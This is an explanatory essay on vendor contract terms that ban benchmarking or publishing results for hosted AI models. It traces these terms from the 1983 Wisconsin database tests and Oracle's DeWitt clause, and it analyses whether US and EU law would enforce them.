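# Benchmarking closed hosted language models: contract bans on testing and what users can infer without independent results

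## Hosted models, benchmarks and the first bans on publishing them

A large language model is a program that produces text or computer code in response to written instructions, called prompts. What it has learned from its training data is stored in its weights, a file of many billions of numbers. Some developers publish the weights, so anyone with suitable computers can download them and test the model privately, as often as they like. Other developers keep the weights and sell access to the model, which is then called a hosted closed model. Users can reach it only by sending prompts over the internet to the vendor's servers, which run the model and return only the output. People typically use a chat page, while programs use an API, the interface through which software sends prompts and receives answers.

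A downloaded model file stays the same, so a tester can repeat last year's test on exactly the same model and examine its internal calculations. With a hosted closed model, every test question passes through the vendor's servers, on an account the vendor can close and under a contract the vendor wrote. The vendor can also change the model while keeping its name. Some of these contracts restrict testing or what a tester may publish. Such terms are much older than language models, and most accounts trace them to a dispute over databases in the early 1980s.

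### What a benchmark run consists of

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to measure and compare systems. For example, an invented insurer called Harbour Mutual wants a model to read claims letters and extract the amount claimed. The tasks in its benchmark are 400 old letters for which its staff know the right answer.

Harbour next has to write a prompt, and both its wording and the choice to include a few worked examples affect the result. Harbour also has to choose the settings, which in many APIs include how much randomness goes into each answer (the "temperature"), how long an answer may run, and whether the model may use tools such as web search. If the length limit is too short, the answer may break off before the model reaches the figure, and Harbour will mark it wrong. A scoring rule that requires an exact match will wrongly reject "1,200 euros" if the answer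 key has "€1200". For longer answers, testers use human graders or a second model, and both make mistakes.

Because of the randomness, the same model may read the same letter correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, so Harbour should run the whole set several times and average the results. Averaging does not reduce the error that comes from using 400 letters as a sample of all the letters Harbour will receive. If the model gets 84% of them right, the standard error from sampling is √(0.84 × 0.16 / 400), or about 1.8 percentage points, and a 95% interval runs from roughly 80% to 88%. A rival model's score of 82% would therefore be only weak evidence that it is worse, although comparing the two models letter by letter would narrow the uncertainty somewhat.

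Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, can also inflate its score. Harbour's private letters are fairly safe from this, but a famous public benchmark's questions circulate on the web, where developers collect training text. Outsiders usually cannot search a closed model's training data to check for them.

Third-party evaluation is testing by someone who neither sells the model nor is controlled by its vendor. Harbour's trial qualifies, but the vendor's own published scores do not, nor does a study whose design and results the vendor controls.

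### Four things a vendor can restrict

A vendor can interfere with benchmarking at four points, and Harbour would lose something different at each.

The vendor can refuse access. Harbour asks for an account and instead gets a sales demonstration using letters the salesperson chose. The demonstration shows almost nothing about how the model would handle Harbour's own letters. No contract term on testing applies, because Harbour never becomes a customer.

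The vendor might instead sell Harbour a subscription to the chat page but forbid automated use, which makes a proper benchmark impractical even if the contract never mentions benchmarks. Staff may still paste in letters by hand, but five runs of 400 letters take 2,000 pastes, or about 67 hours at two minutes each.

A restriction on competitive purpose, by contrast, depends on who is testing the model and why. Suppose Harbour owns a small firm that sells claims software to other insurers. Harbour's purchasing department may test the model to decide whether to buy it, but the software firm may not use the same letters and script to find out whether its own product is better. A competing-use clause is similar, but it forbids using a service to build a rival product. The two restrictions can overlap, since a company that builds a rival will usually want to measure it against the original.

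Finally, the vendor can let Harbour run any tests it wants and forbid it to publish the results. Harbour can still make a sound purchase, but the insurer in the next town cannot learn from those results and has to repeat the work. Nobody outside Harbour can check whether the tests were any good.

An anti-benchmarking clause is a contract term that forbids testing a product's performance or publishing the results. The best-known early example restricted only publication.

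### The Wisconsin benchmark and Oracle

In 1981 David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, was finishing an experimental database machine called DIRECT and wanted to know how fast it was. No standard test existed, DeWitt later recalled in *The Wisconsin Benchmark*, so he and his colleagues Dina Bitton and Carolyn Turbyfill made one. They ran it on DIRECT and on several relational databases (programs that store data in tables and answer queries about it), including Oracle, then a young product.

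In *Benchmarking Database Systems*, Bitton, DeWitt and Turbyfill (1983) filled their tables with artificial data so that they could write queries that returned exactly 1% or 10% of the rows. They ran queries one at a time on machines with no other users. Each query ran ten times, alternating between two tables of 10,000 rows so that data left in memory from one run would not speed up the next, and they reported the average elapsed time. In the results below, an index is a lookup structure that saves the system from reading a whole table, and a join matches up rows from different tables.

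| Task | Oracle | INGRES (commercial version) | IDM 500 (without accelerator) | DIRECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Select 100 of 10,000 rows, no index | 194.2 s | 38.4 s | 31.7 s | 43.0 s |
| Select 1,000 of 10,000 rows, clustered index | 130.0 s | 18.9 s | 9.9 s | 46.0 s |
| Selection and join, no index | over 300 min | 1.8 min | over 300 min | 10.2 min |
| Selection and join, clustered index | 7.94 min | 0.90 min | 0.52 min | 10.21 min |
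| Reduce 10,000 rows to 100 distinct ones | 828.5 s | 26.4 s | 29.3 s | 2,068.0 s |
| Add one row, no index | 1.2 s | 1.4 s | 0.9 s | not measured |

Oracle took about five times as long as commercial INGRES on the simplest selection. Bitton and colleagues wrote that they were "very puzzled" and could not locate the cause, but thought it obvious that the system had "serious performance problems". Oracle was slightly faster than commercial INGRES at adding a row. Like Oracle, the IDM 500 needed more than five hours for the join without an index. The Wisconsin group also reported that its own machine was the worst in the table at removing duplicates.

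Oracle had some grounds to object to the test. The group tried to give it a megabyte of buffer memory, but it would not run reliably, so they cut the buffer to about 50 kilobytes, against 800 for commercial INGRES. They found virtually no difference when they ran INGRES with only 40 kilobytes, but that didn't show whether the smaller buffer slowed Oracle. They also thanked staff of the companies behind INGRES and the IDM 500 for help with the tests, whereas their help with Oracle came from people at Tektronix, an electronics firm. All the measurements covered a single user, while a working database usually serves many. DeWitt acknowledged that limit in a note at the front, dated 14 December 1983, where he also warned that the results described the systems at one point in time. None of this comes close to explaining a fivefold gap on a trivial query, though a vendor could fairly have asked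 to see its product tested again with its own engineers present.

What happened next is less well documented. DeWitt wrote in his own later chapter that the chief executive of one of the companies repeatedly contacted the chairman of his department to complain that the group had not represented the product fairly. In that passage he does not name the executive or mention any demand for a dismissal. The famous version came later. Dyck (2002), in *DB Test Pioneer Makes History*, quoted DeWitt as recalling that Larry Ellison, the head of Oracle, telephoned the chairman and said, "You have to fire this guy." Some years later DeWitt told the story again to a reporter for Computerworld's *Database pioneer head SQL Server lab* and joked that Ellison had not "quite understood the concept of tenure". (Dyck calls DeWitt an assistant professor at the time, a rank that normally comes before tenure, so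 one of these details is probably loose.)

DeWitt has told this story consistently, and his chapter supports the milder part of it. But he says the call went to the chairman, so his account is secondhand, and neither article quotes the chairman or Ellison. The claim that Ellison also barred Oracle from hiring Wisconsin graduates is even less well supported. It appears in an old Wikipedia passage copied into a blog post, *The DeWitt Clause*, whose author asked whether it was true. Dan Luu repeated it in *That time Oracle tried to have a professor fired for benchmarking* (2014) with the words "it's said".

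An Oracle licence in a 2007 securities filing forbids customers to disclose benchmark results without the company's prior written consent, and Oracle (2026) still has such a term in a licence for federal customers. It is less certain when the clause began. Slides from a 2026 talk at FOSDEM, a conference for open-source developers, date it to 1982, but the paper with Oracle's timings carries a note from December 1983. The shorter version that Bitton, DeWitt and Turbyfill presented at a conference the same year covered only INGRES and the IDM 500. Early results may have reached Oracle before the paper did. Still, the popular accounts cite no licence text from the 1980s, and the claim that DeWitt's results led Oracle to add the clause rests on retelling. The claim is plausible, and the industry accepted it enough to call such terms "DeWitt clauses".

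DeWitt thought the benchmark mattered because it named the products. Vendors answered each other with new figures at every release and fixed the weaknesses the tests had exposed, so the large gaps of 1983 gradually closed. Members of the group later designed tests for many simultaneous users, but measured only one system in each to avoid another fight. The vendors ignored the results, and DeWitt wrote that, in retrospect, being "gun shy" was a mistake.

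### How the term spread

DeWitt told Dyck that "everybody soon inserted this clause" except IBM. The IBM licence wording that Luu reproduced let customers disclose results if they published their complete method, installed the latest updates and followed IBM's tuning advice. By 2003, Moran's *The Devil's in the DeWitt Clause* listed Microsoft, Oracle and Sybase as vendors that used the clause. Such bans then spread beyond databases. A 2005 guide by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, put bans on public criticism first among common licence terms that harm consumers, and Luu found anti-benchmarking clauses in software from compilers to cloud services.

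Those conditions address vendors' most reasonable complaint, that many benchmarks are bad. Dicken, an engineer at the database company PlanetScale, concedes in *Transparency in benchmarking* that people often run them poorly, sometimes out of malice and sometimes out of ignorance. PlanetScale nevertheless replaced its ban with a reciprocal testing clause, which allows published benchmarks if the tester discloses the method and permits tests of its own products. Cube's *DeWitt Clause or Can You Benchmark a Database*, a survey last updated in June 2022, found similar terms at Amazon Web Services and Databricks. Databricks had made the change in November 2021, during a public dispute with its competitor Snowflake over whose product was faster, and explained it in *Eliminating the DeWitt Clause for Database Benchmarking*. Snowflake then relaxed its own terms. The requirement to permit tests does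 not burden a university, which has no product to test, but it puts pressure on a rival that wants to publish comparisons while banning tests of its own service.

Other cloud vendors went further than Oracle by banning the tests themselves. An Oracle customer in the 1980s could time the program on its own machine as long as it didn't disclose the results. Cloudera, which sells a data platform, had terms, quoted by Cube, that forbade customers to use the service to monitor its performance or for "any benchmarking or competitive purposes". Salesforce, whose business software runs on its own servers, had nearly the same wording in 2014. Luu suspected that this was why CloudHarmony, which tracked the uptime of cloud services, left Salesforce out.

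## What current AI contracts forbid

Some AI companies have carried the old software bans into their contracts. Cognition sells Windsurf, a coding tool that uses language models. Its *Enterprise Terms of Service* (2026), last updated on January 15, forbids customers to "publicly publish benchmarks or performance information about the Services". If Harbour Mutual bought Windsurf for its programmers, it could time their work with and without the tool and use the results to decide whether to renew. Cognition counts a customer's consultants among the authorized users, so Harbour could hire an outside expert to run the trial. But it could not put the figures on its website. "Performance information" is much broader than benchmark results, and might include a programmer's blog post about how often Windsurf broke working code.

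Under the contract's marketing section, a customer who agrees to Cognition's request for a written case study will help describe how the project turned out. Only customers with good results therefore have a way to tell the public about them.

Luma AI makes video and images rather than text, so it serves mainly as a comparison here. Its *Terms of Service* (2026), updated on May 14, forbid customers to "publish benchmarks or performance information about the Services". Eight words in a row match Cognition's clause, so both companies probably used a common template. Luma AI also forbids customers to use the service through software tools, agents or robots, which would rule out a scripted test even if the tester kept the results private. LexisNexis, which sells legal research, similarly bars programmatic access. Separate terms apply to Luma AI's API and enterprise customers, for whom a ban on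 software access would make little sense. Luma AI reserves the right to use data about its customers' activity for its own benchmarking.

Fireworks AI, which charges developers to use language models on its servers, bans testing itself, even though anyone can download the weights of many of those models. ConductAtlas' *Acceptable Use Restrictions*, a page from a website that archives companies' terms, quotes the version dated July 10, 2026, under which customers may not use the service "for benchmarking or competitive analysis of the Service". ConductAtlas' machine-written summary describes this as a ban on benchmarks "for competitive purposes", which would allow Harbour's purchasing department to run its test. But in the contract, "competitive" describes only the analysis. On the plainer reading, Harbour may not run its 400 claims letters through the service even to choose a supplier. The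 same sentence also bans any use "otherwise to our detriment or disadvantage", which Fireworks AI could apply to any test in which its service did badly.

### Oracle's cloud agreement

Oracle, whose database did badly in the Wisconsin tests, now also sells access to language models through its Generative AI cloud service (Oracle, 2026). Its old licence restricted only the publication of results, but its cloud agreements restrict testing too. The agreements for the Bahamas and Australia forbid customers to "perform or disclose any benchmarking or availability testing of the Services" unless the service specifications permit it (Oracle, 2023). The ban is in an acceptable-use policy, which Oracle extended to AI functions in terms that took effect on September 26, 2025 (Oracle, 2025). Oracle may suspend customers if it believes they have broken the policy, and they must keep paying while suspended.

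The AI terms also require customers to "independently verify the accuracy and appropriateness of AI Functionality and Output" before they use it. The obvious way for Harbour to verify the accuracy of a system that reads claims letters is to run it on letters with known answers, which is a benchmark. Harbour could argue that the AI terms, which Oracle treats as part of the service specifications, permit such a test and prevail wherever they conflict with the cloud agreement.

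Oracle might reply that checking individual answers as they arrive is not benchmarking. An older copy of Oracle's testing policy makes a similar distinction, allowing customers to test whether a function works but not to use those tests to measure performance. Harbour seems to have the better argument for a private trial, since Oracle can hardly demand verification while forbidding the tests needed for it, but that argument does not justify publishing the results.

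Two other rules in the AI terms could apply even to a tester who never calculates a score. Customers may not bypass safeguards, which rules out many tests of whether the safeguards work. They also may not try to "reconstruct or infer training data", which, read literally, forbids checking for contamination.

### Competing-use clauses

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* govern business use of its Claude models through the API, and their list of use restrictions does not mention benchmarks. Customers may not "access the Services to build a competing product or service", such as by training a competing model. They also may not reverse engineer the service or help anyone else do either. The terms make customers responsible for evaluating whether the outputs suit their purpose, so Anthropic must expect some testing.

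Whether a benchmark can break a competing-use clause depends on what the tester does with the answers. Harbour's purchasing department builds nothing by testing Claude, and neither does a university that publishes a ranking, even if Anthropic's rivals read it. Harbour's small software firm is a harder case, assuming its claims software competes with Anthropic. If the firm runs Claude and its own product on the same letters and prints the scores in a brochure, it has measured a competitor but hasn't built anything.

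If the company's engineers then study every letter on which Claude did better and rework their product until it performs as well, testing has become part of development, and Anthropic could fairly argue that they used Claude to build a rival. The clause clearly applies if they train their own model on Claude's answers.

Companies word these clauses differently, and the wording can decide the cases in the middle.

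| Contract | Limits on competing use | Separate limit on benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Building a competing product, including training a competing model | None in the list of use restrictions |
| Cognition | Developing competing products, or training any AI model, without written approval | Publishing results |
| Fireworks AI, in the copy at ConductAtlas | Using the service in competition, or developing competing products | Running tests |
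| Luma AI | Competing with the company; creating, testing or training any AI model | Publishing results |
| Oracle | Building or supporting competing products, directly or indirectly; using output to create, train or improve other AI | Running tests and disclosing results |

Luma AI's word "test" could cover even the brochure, because the firm would be using Luma AI's output to test another model. Oracle's word "improve" could apply to the engineers who rework their product. Anthropic's clause is the least restrictive of the five for testers.

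### What surveys show about other developers

Three recent studies compared the terms of AI services, but none counted benchmarking bans. In *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026) examined the terms that Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI had on their websites in November 2025. They listed each clause in Anthropic's terms, the most extensive of the five, then checked the other companies' terms against that list and added any clauses it lacked. The 15 categories in their summary table include weapons and child safety but not benchmarking.

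That is mild evidence that none of the five had a prominent ban. But Davidson and colleagues based their categories on Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms, so an unusual clause in another company's terms could fall under a broad category such as "platform abuse". They also found Google's rules scattered over several documents. Their discussion mentions benchmarking once, noting that companies building their own AI may find it hard to compare it with OpenAI's or Anthropic's models without breaking the terms.

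Davidson and colleagues were more troubled by restrictions on subject matter. Anthropic, for example, bars systems that infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. A psychologist who wants to measure how well Claude reads emotions might break that rule without competing with anyone or publishing the results. It is unclear whether testing a forbidden use counts as engaging in it, so a cautious researcher would not run the test. Davidson and colleagues propose a standard "Research Use" addendum that would permit genuine research under ethical oversight.

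*Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examines the consumer terms of ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral's Le Chat as of November 6, 2025. Two people answered 59 questions about each service, and a team member with experience of legal terms settled their disagreements. The paper's summary of its questions includes reverse engineering and training other models, but not benchmarking. Every service except DeepSeek forbade users to train models on its outputs. Mistral also forbade customers to report a "serious incident" to an authority unless AI law required it. Of the terms the paper describes, this is the closest to a limit on disclosing bad results, though it concerns harm rather than scores. The study left out enterprise services, so it can't show what a company like Harbour would have to sign.

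*The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) has the largest sample, covering the terms of 86 tools, collected between January and May 2025. Newman and Sawicki looked for clauses on copyright, disputes and changes to the terms, but not for benchmarking bans. Their sample would also have missed Oracle's ban, because they excluded the AI infrastructure that Amazon, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle sell. They also dropped several business products, such as IBM Watson, whose makers rely heavily on private contracts. Most of the providers in the sample could change their terms at any time, so any list of bans may go out of date quickly.

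ConductAtlas publishes figures on how many platforms have similar clauses, but they cover a very broad type of clause and don't measure how common benchmarking bans are. It labels Fireworks AI's clause as common to 250 of 343 platforms, and its *Prohibition on Publishing Benchmarks* (2026) gives 281 of 352 for Luma AI's. The site's examples of how other platforms handle Luma AI's ban are a Tinder rule against displaying contact details and a Mailchimp rule about sending content through another service.

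Researchers who compared the terms of OpenAI, Google, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek reported no benchmarking ban, but they weren't looking for one, so their surveys are only weak evidence that none exists. Neither the five-provider study nor the six-service study covered Meta. A buyer who needs a firm answer about any of these companies has to read its current business contract and the policies that contract incorporates.

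### One model under several contracts

Which ban applies, if any, can also depend on the company that runs the model. Meta has published the weights of its Llama models, so Harbour can download one and test it on its own computers without accepting any host's terms of service. If Harbour uses the same model on servers run by Oracle or Fireworks AI, that company's ban applies.

Customers may be bound by terms beyond the host's own contract. Oracle (2026) appends six Llama licences, xAI's acceptable-use policy and Google Cloud's service terms to its service descriptions. In its AI terms, Oracle warns customers that outside providers may impose stricter restrictions than its own. Harbour would therefore have to read the cloud agreement, the AI terms and the model developer's conditions to know what it could test.

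The pattern is reversed for Claude, where the host adds an express permission to benchmark. Harbour can buy Claude directly from Anthropic or through Bedrock, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) service that offers models from several developers. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* reproduces Anthropic's terms for Bedrock customers, so they are still bound by Anthropic's conditions. But AWS's own service terms also apply to them, and those terms expressly allow benchmarks.

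When several hosts offer the same model, a tester can sometimes choose one whose contract restricts testing less. The results then apply to the model as that host runs it. Another host may use different settings or hardware, so a buyer there can't assume the same speed or accuracy.

### Reciprocal testing clauses

Section 1.8 of the AWS service terms, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Benchmark Reciprocity Clause*, allows customers to test AWS services and disclose the results, on two conditions. They must provide "all information necessary to replicate such Benchmark", and they must agree that AWS may test their products and publish what it finds, "irrespective of any restrictions on Benchmarks" in their own terms.

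*Copyleft vs the DeWitt Clause* (2020), a Small Datum blog post written during a benchmarking quarrel between AWS and Microsoft, compares the effect to copyleft. Copyleft licences let people distribute modified versions of software only if they pass on the same freedoms. Similarly, a rival that bans tests of its own product would no longer be able to enforce that ban against AWS if it benchmarked AWS. The blogger is not a lawyer and raises this only as a possibility.

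The clause's conditions apply to anyone who performs a benchmark, including a private buyer who never publishes it. Read literally, the clause would require Harbour to give AWS everything needed to repeat its test, including 400 letters full of claimants' personal details. AWS may never ask for the letters, but before the trial Harbour should settle whether it would have to hand them over. Harbour would also be agreeing to let AWS test the claims software that Harbour's subsidiary sells.

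Google had stricter terms for Cloud Spanner, one of its database services. *DeWitt Clause*, a post on Google's developer forum, quotes a clause that allowed customers to run tests but required them, before publishing the results, to get Google's written consent and supply the details needed to repeat the test. Because Google could approve flattering results and refuse the rest, the clause was closer to Oracle's old licence than to the AWS clause.

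Databricks adopted reciprocal terms when it dropped its ban in 2021. In the announcement, quoted by the blog Curated SQL, Justin Olsson and Reynold Xin of Databricks called such bans bad for customers and for innovation. They also mentioned that the company had just set an official record on TPC-DS, a standard database test. That record gave Databricks an obvious interest in comparisons, which may explain the timing but doesn't make the argument wrong.

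### Vendors' reasons for restricting tests

According to Curated SQL, the usual official reason for the bans is to prevent rigged or invalid comparisons. The blogger responds that testers should publish their configuration so others can check it, and that readers should ignore anyone who refuses.

Language model vendors have good grounds for the complaint. A tester may carelessly set the length limit too low, or dishonestly try ten prompts on the favoured model, keep the best one, and give the rival a single careless prompt. Publishing the prompts and settings would reveal the low length limit, but readers could see the uneven effort only if the tester also disclosed the discarded prompts.

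Disclosure works less well for language models than it did for databases. Anyone could reuse the Wisconsin queries without spoiling them, but publishing Harbour's 400 letters with the answers would risk contamination, and privacy law might forbid it. Harbour could instead publish its prompts, settings, scoring rule and a few invented sample letters, and let a trusted outsider examine the rest. Readers would then have to rely on that outsider, which is worse than being able to repeat the test themselves.

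Even so, the risk of bad tests is a much better reason to put conditions on publication than to ban testing. A badly designed private trial misleads only the company that ran it. And when a vendor forbids everyone to run benchmarks, as Fireworks AI does, nobody can lawfully repeat a faulty test to show what went wrong.

Another concern is that a rival will collect a model's answers under cover of testing and train its own model on them. Disclosing the test method does not prevent this, because a rival can publish a sound method and still keep the answers. But the vendor can forbid the copying directly, as Anthropic does, without stopping anyone from measuring the model. A ban on benchmarks adds little protection and restricts many harmless testers. Harbour's five runs would produce 2,000 short answers, nearly all of them sums of money, which would be of very little use for training a rival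 model. Pandit and colleagues think that even the bans on training go too far in consumer contracts, because they treat a hobbyist like a commercial competitor.

Vendors can also object to tests of unfinished products, since people may judge the final version by an early version's poor score. Testers can reduce that risk by stating the version and the date. But the vendor of a hosted model may withdraw that version, and then nobody can repeat the test.

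The objection would be too broad if vendors could apply it to every product they might change. The vendors of all six services that Pandit and colleagues studied reserved the right to change them without notice, so none of those services would ever be ready for a test. Vendors could easily write a narrower rule. Cognition's contract already defines "Beta Products" and describes them as experimental, but its ban on publishing benchmarks also covers the finished services.

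## Whether the bans hold in law, and how they deter testing anyway

A vendor's reasons for a ban do not determine whether a court would enforce it. The first American ruling on a benchmarking ban apparently came in January 2003, when a New York judge stopped a software company from using one, though for much narrower reasons than that outcome suggests.

### The case against Network Associates

Network Associates sold McAfee antivirus software and a firewall called Gauntlet. The ruling in *People v. Network Associates* (2003) quotes a notice that the company put on its disks and its download page. In the notice, the company told customers to read the licence agreement in the box, then listed "other rules and regulations". One barred customers from showing anyone else "the result of any benchmark test" without the company's written approval, and another barred them from publishing reviews without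 its consent.

In July 1999 the online magazine Network World Fusion compared six firewalls. Network Associates had apparently refused permission to review its firewall, Gauntlet, but the magazine included it anyway. Gauntlet did poorly, and the company protested, quoting the notice. New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, investigated and took the company to court under state laws against deceptive business practices.

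Network Associates replied that nobody had shown that the notice misled or deterred any customer. It also produced other companies' licences as evidence that the industry accepted such bans. Judge Marilyn Shafer held that the attorney general needed to show only that the wording could deceive people. The licence in the box described itself as the entire agreement and contained no limit on reviews or benchmarks. A customer who read both the notice and the licence could therefore reasonably conclude that the "rules and regulations" came from an outside authority, such as the law.

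Shafer barred the company from selling software with that notice. She did not forbid future restrictions on benchmarks, but the company had to tell the attorney general 30 days before imposing any. She also ordered a count of the copies sold with the notice, because Spitzer wanted a penalty of 50 cents for each.

The lawyers Richard Raysman, Peter Brown and David Crowell, in FindLaw's *N.Y. Case Calls Software License Speech Restrictions Into Question* (2003), called the decision "somewhat narrow". The court did not go as far as Spitzer, who had also argued that the restriction was illegal in itself. The lawyers advised vendors to keep all their agreements about a product consistent. A vendor can avoid Network Associates' mistake by putting the ban in the contract, as Cognition does, so the ruling is of little help against current AI terms.

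A 2002 amendment to the Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act, a proposed state law on software licences, dealt with the restriction more directly. It would have made a contract term unenforceable if it stopped end users from lawfully discussing generally available software in public. But only Maryland and Virginia had adopted the Act by early 2003, FindLaw reported, and critics doubted that the amendment would protect magazine reviewers or customers with negotiated licences. The amendment also applied only where the vendor made a "copy" available, which customers of a hosted model never receive.

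### The Consumer Review Fairness Act

In 2016 Congress passed a broader law, the Consumer Review Fairness Act (U.S. Code, *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*). It voids any term in a "form contract" that prohibits or restricts a customer's review, "performance assessment" or similar analysis of what the seller provides. On any ordinary reading, a published accuracy score is a performance assessment. The Act also makes it unlawful to offer a contract containing such a term, so officials can act before a vendor has enforced it against anyone.

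The definition of a form contract limits this protection. The terms must be standardized, and the seller must have imposed them on "an individual without a meaningful opportunity" to negotiate. The reviewer must also be an individual who is a party to the contract. Harbour Mutual is a company, so it probably has no protection even if it accepted the vendor's standard terms unchanged. Its case is even weaker if its lawyers negotiated those terms.

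The law firm ZwillGen also says, in *The Consumer Review Fairness Act May Require Changes to Your Online Terms*, that the Act probably doesn't cover contracts between businesses. Mitchell (2021), a lawyer who writes about software, applied the Act to DeWitt clauses in *Specifically Regulating Standardized Contracting*. He thought vendors could still put them in negotiated deals, which include nearly all large corporate ones. He was unsure whether the Act exempted every sale to a business, but he suspected that vendors broke the law when they put the clauses in self-serve or consumer terms.

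If Mitchell is right, Luma AI's ban on publishing benchmarks is legally doubtful, at least for individual subscribers who have to accept the terms as written. A freelance programmer might be protected too, because the definition requires the customer to be an individual but does not mention the purpose of the purchase. For academics, much depends on who accepted the terms. A researcher who opened an account in her own name has a much better argument than a colleague who ran the same test on the university's account.

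Even for individuals, the Act protects what they communicate and does not mention testing. Fireworks AI's terms forbid customers to run benchmarks, so customers who comply have no benchmark results to publish. A customer could argue that this ban restricts their ability to publish an assessment. The argument seems sound, since vendors could otherwise avoid the Act by banning the test instead of the report, but a court would have to accept it.

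The Act also lets a contract forbid the disclosure of trade secrets and of confidential "commercial or financial information obtained from a person". A vendor would have a weak case for applying this exception to scores that customers measured themselves, even if it declared its performance figures confidential, because the customers did not obtain those scores from the vendor. If a confidentiality label were enough, the Act's protection for a "performance assessment" would cover almost nothing. The vendor would have a stronger case if a customer published the vendor's internal documents, or details of an unreleased model shared in confidence.

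The Federal Trade Commission and state officials enforce the Act. It contains no provision for customers to sue, but a customer sued for breach could argue that the term was void. Goldman (2023), in *Form “Non-Disparagement” Clause Violated Consumer Review Fairness Act*, discusses a state's case under the Act against Ideal Horizon Benefits and credits the law with largely ending businesses' use of contracts to control reviews. That case concerned a ban on disparagement, so it supports Mitchell's view of benchmarks only indirectly.

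### The European right to test a program

The European Union's Software Directive gives users a right to test programs, and a contract cannot take that right away. The directive was written for software that people install, and it fits hosted models badly.

The preamble is more helpful to testers than the binding rule. Under recital 14, nobody should prevent a person with "a right to use a computer program" from observing, studying or testing how it functions, as long as that person does not infringe its copyright. Harbour has a right to use the hosted model, so it seems to qualify. But the binding rule, in Article 5, gives the right to a person entitled to use "a copy of a computer program". In *SAS Institute v WPL* (2012), the EU's highest court, the ECJ, likewise ruled on a licensee who had "obtained a copy".

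Harbour could argue that the copy on the vendor's server is enough, because Article 5 requires a right to use a copy, not possession of one. The vendor could reply that Article 5 is an exception to copyright, needed by people who install a program because they have to copy it to run it. Harbour only sends prompts, and the vendor's objection rests on the contract. The vendor's reply seems stronger, though the wording of Article 5 does not settle the matter.

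The purpose of Harbour's test could still be an obstacle. Article 5 allows testing "to determine the ideas and principles" behind a program, whereas Harbour wants to know how often the model misreads a claims letter. The article also doesn't mention publication. Even if it applied to hosted models, a vendor could argue that customers may test freely but must keep the results to themselves, much as Oracle's old licence required.

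### Henderson and Lemley's argument

Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, argue more generally in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025) that American courts may refuse to enforce many of the terms AI companies impose.

A contractual ban on testing binds a user only if a contract exists. Courts generally enforce terms that a user clicked to accept, but not terms that were only posted on a website. They sometimes enforce terms mentioned in a notice beside a sign-in button. People who run benchmarks can rarely argue that they never agreed, because they normally need an account to send thousands of prompts and probably accepted the terms to get it.

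Henderson and Lemley's main argument concerns ownership. Copyright probably does not protect a model's outputs, which have no human author, or its weights, which they think a court could treat as purely functional. A vendor therefore has little chance of suing for infringement and must rely on the contract. But federal copyright law overrides, or "preempts", state-law claims, including contract claims, that amount to copyright claims under another name.

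Courts disagree about how far preemption goes. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court in Chicago held that a simple contract between two parties is not equivalent to copyright, and many courts have followed it. The appeals court in New York took a different view in 2022, rejecting a claim by Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, that Google had copied its transcriptions in breach of its terms. Genius did not own the lyrics, and the court found that it was trying to control copying through a contract. In 2024 a California judge, William Alsup, went further when the social network X sued Bright Data for collecting and selling public posts. He held that X's terms would create a private copyright system in conflict with the one Congress had enacted.

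Henderson and Lemley expect competing-use clauses to be the least enforceable under this reasoning. A company that forbids customers to train a model on its outputs is trying to control the copying of text it doesn't own. Such clauses may also violate antitrust law, or courts may refuse to enforce them as contrary to public policy.

A ban on publishing benchmarks is harder to attack this way. Harbour can announce that a model read 84% of its letters correctly without copying any of the model's answers. The vendor's complaint is only that Harbour broke a promise to keep the score private, as it might break a confidentiality agreement. Genius and X were trying to stop others from copying material on their sites, whereas Harbour produced the score itself. That difference weakens the argument Harbour could make that preemption can also cover facts, which nobody can own.

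Alsup also said that he was not concerned with "an arm's length contract between two sophisticated parties", a description that fits a negotiated agreement between an insurer and an AI company. Henderson and Lemley accept that courts may enforce some terms against users who actually agreed to them. Their argument is therefore weakest against negotiated business contracts, which the Consumer Review Fairness Act also does not cover.

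A vendor that proved a breach might still recover little in damages. It would have to show how much it lost because of the publication, and if the score was accurate, much of that loss would come from customers learning accurate information about the model. The vendor also could not use the contract against a newspaper that repeated the score, because the newspaper never agreed to it. A court order telling Harbour to take the results down might be worth more to the vendor than damages, if it came before others had copied them.

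In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people with lawful access to a computer system do not violate federal anti-hacking law merely by breaking the rules on how to use it. A tester with a valid account who breaks a benchmarking ban is therefore unlikely to face more than a contract claim.

### Why doubtful bans still deter people

Few testers will take these arguments to court. The vendor of a hosted model can close the tester's account, as Henderson and Lemley point out, and does not need a court's permission to do so. If Harbour's claims department depends on the model, its work stops that day. Oracle's terms also require customers to keep paying during a suspension.

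Harbour also gains very little by publishing, since the benefit goes mostly to other insurers. Even if its lawyers think the vendor would lose a lawsuit, they may decide that helping competitors is not worth a small risk of losing the service or paying for a long case. Some people may also obey the bans out of principle. Henderson and Lemley cite research by the legal scholar Tess Wilkinson-Ryan, who found that people feel they should keep to contracts even when the law would not enforce them.

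Vendors' claims about their own restraint don't reliably show how much a clause deters testing. Network Associates told the attorney general that it had never enforced its ban or withheld consent for a review, but it had apparently refused Network World Fusion and did quote the ban when it protested. FindLaw also described press reports of testers who gave in to vendors' threats, and of publications that left products out of comparisons after the manufacturers cited a benchmarking ban.

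The same thing may be happening with AI. Henderson and Lemley found that, up to early 2025, no model developer had sued for damages or a court order to enforce its terms. They suggest that AI companies may hold back because they collect training data from websites whose own terms often forbid it, and a court victory for the companies' terms would strengthen the websites' terms too. But Henderson and Lemley also write that AI companies have threatened researchers who published unwelcome results, accusing them of breaking the terms by training models on the outputs. They don't name the companies or the researchers, so readers cannot judge whether the accusations were fair.

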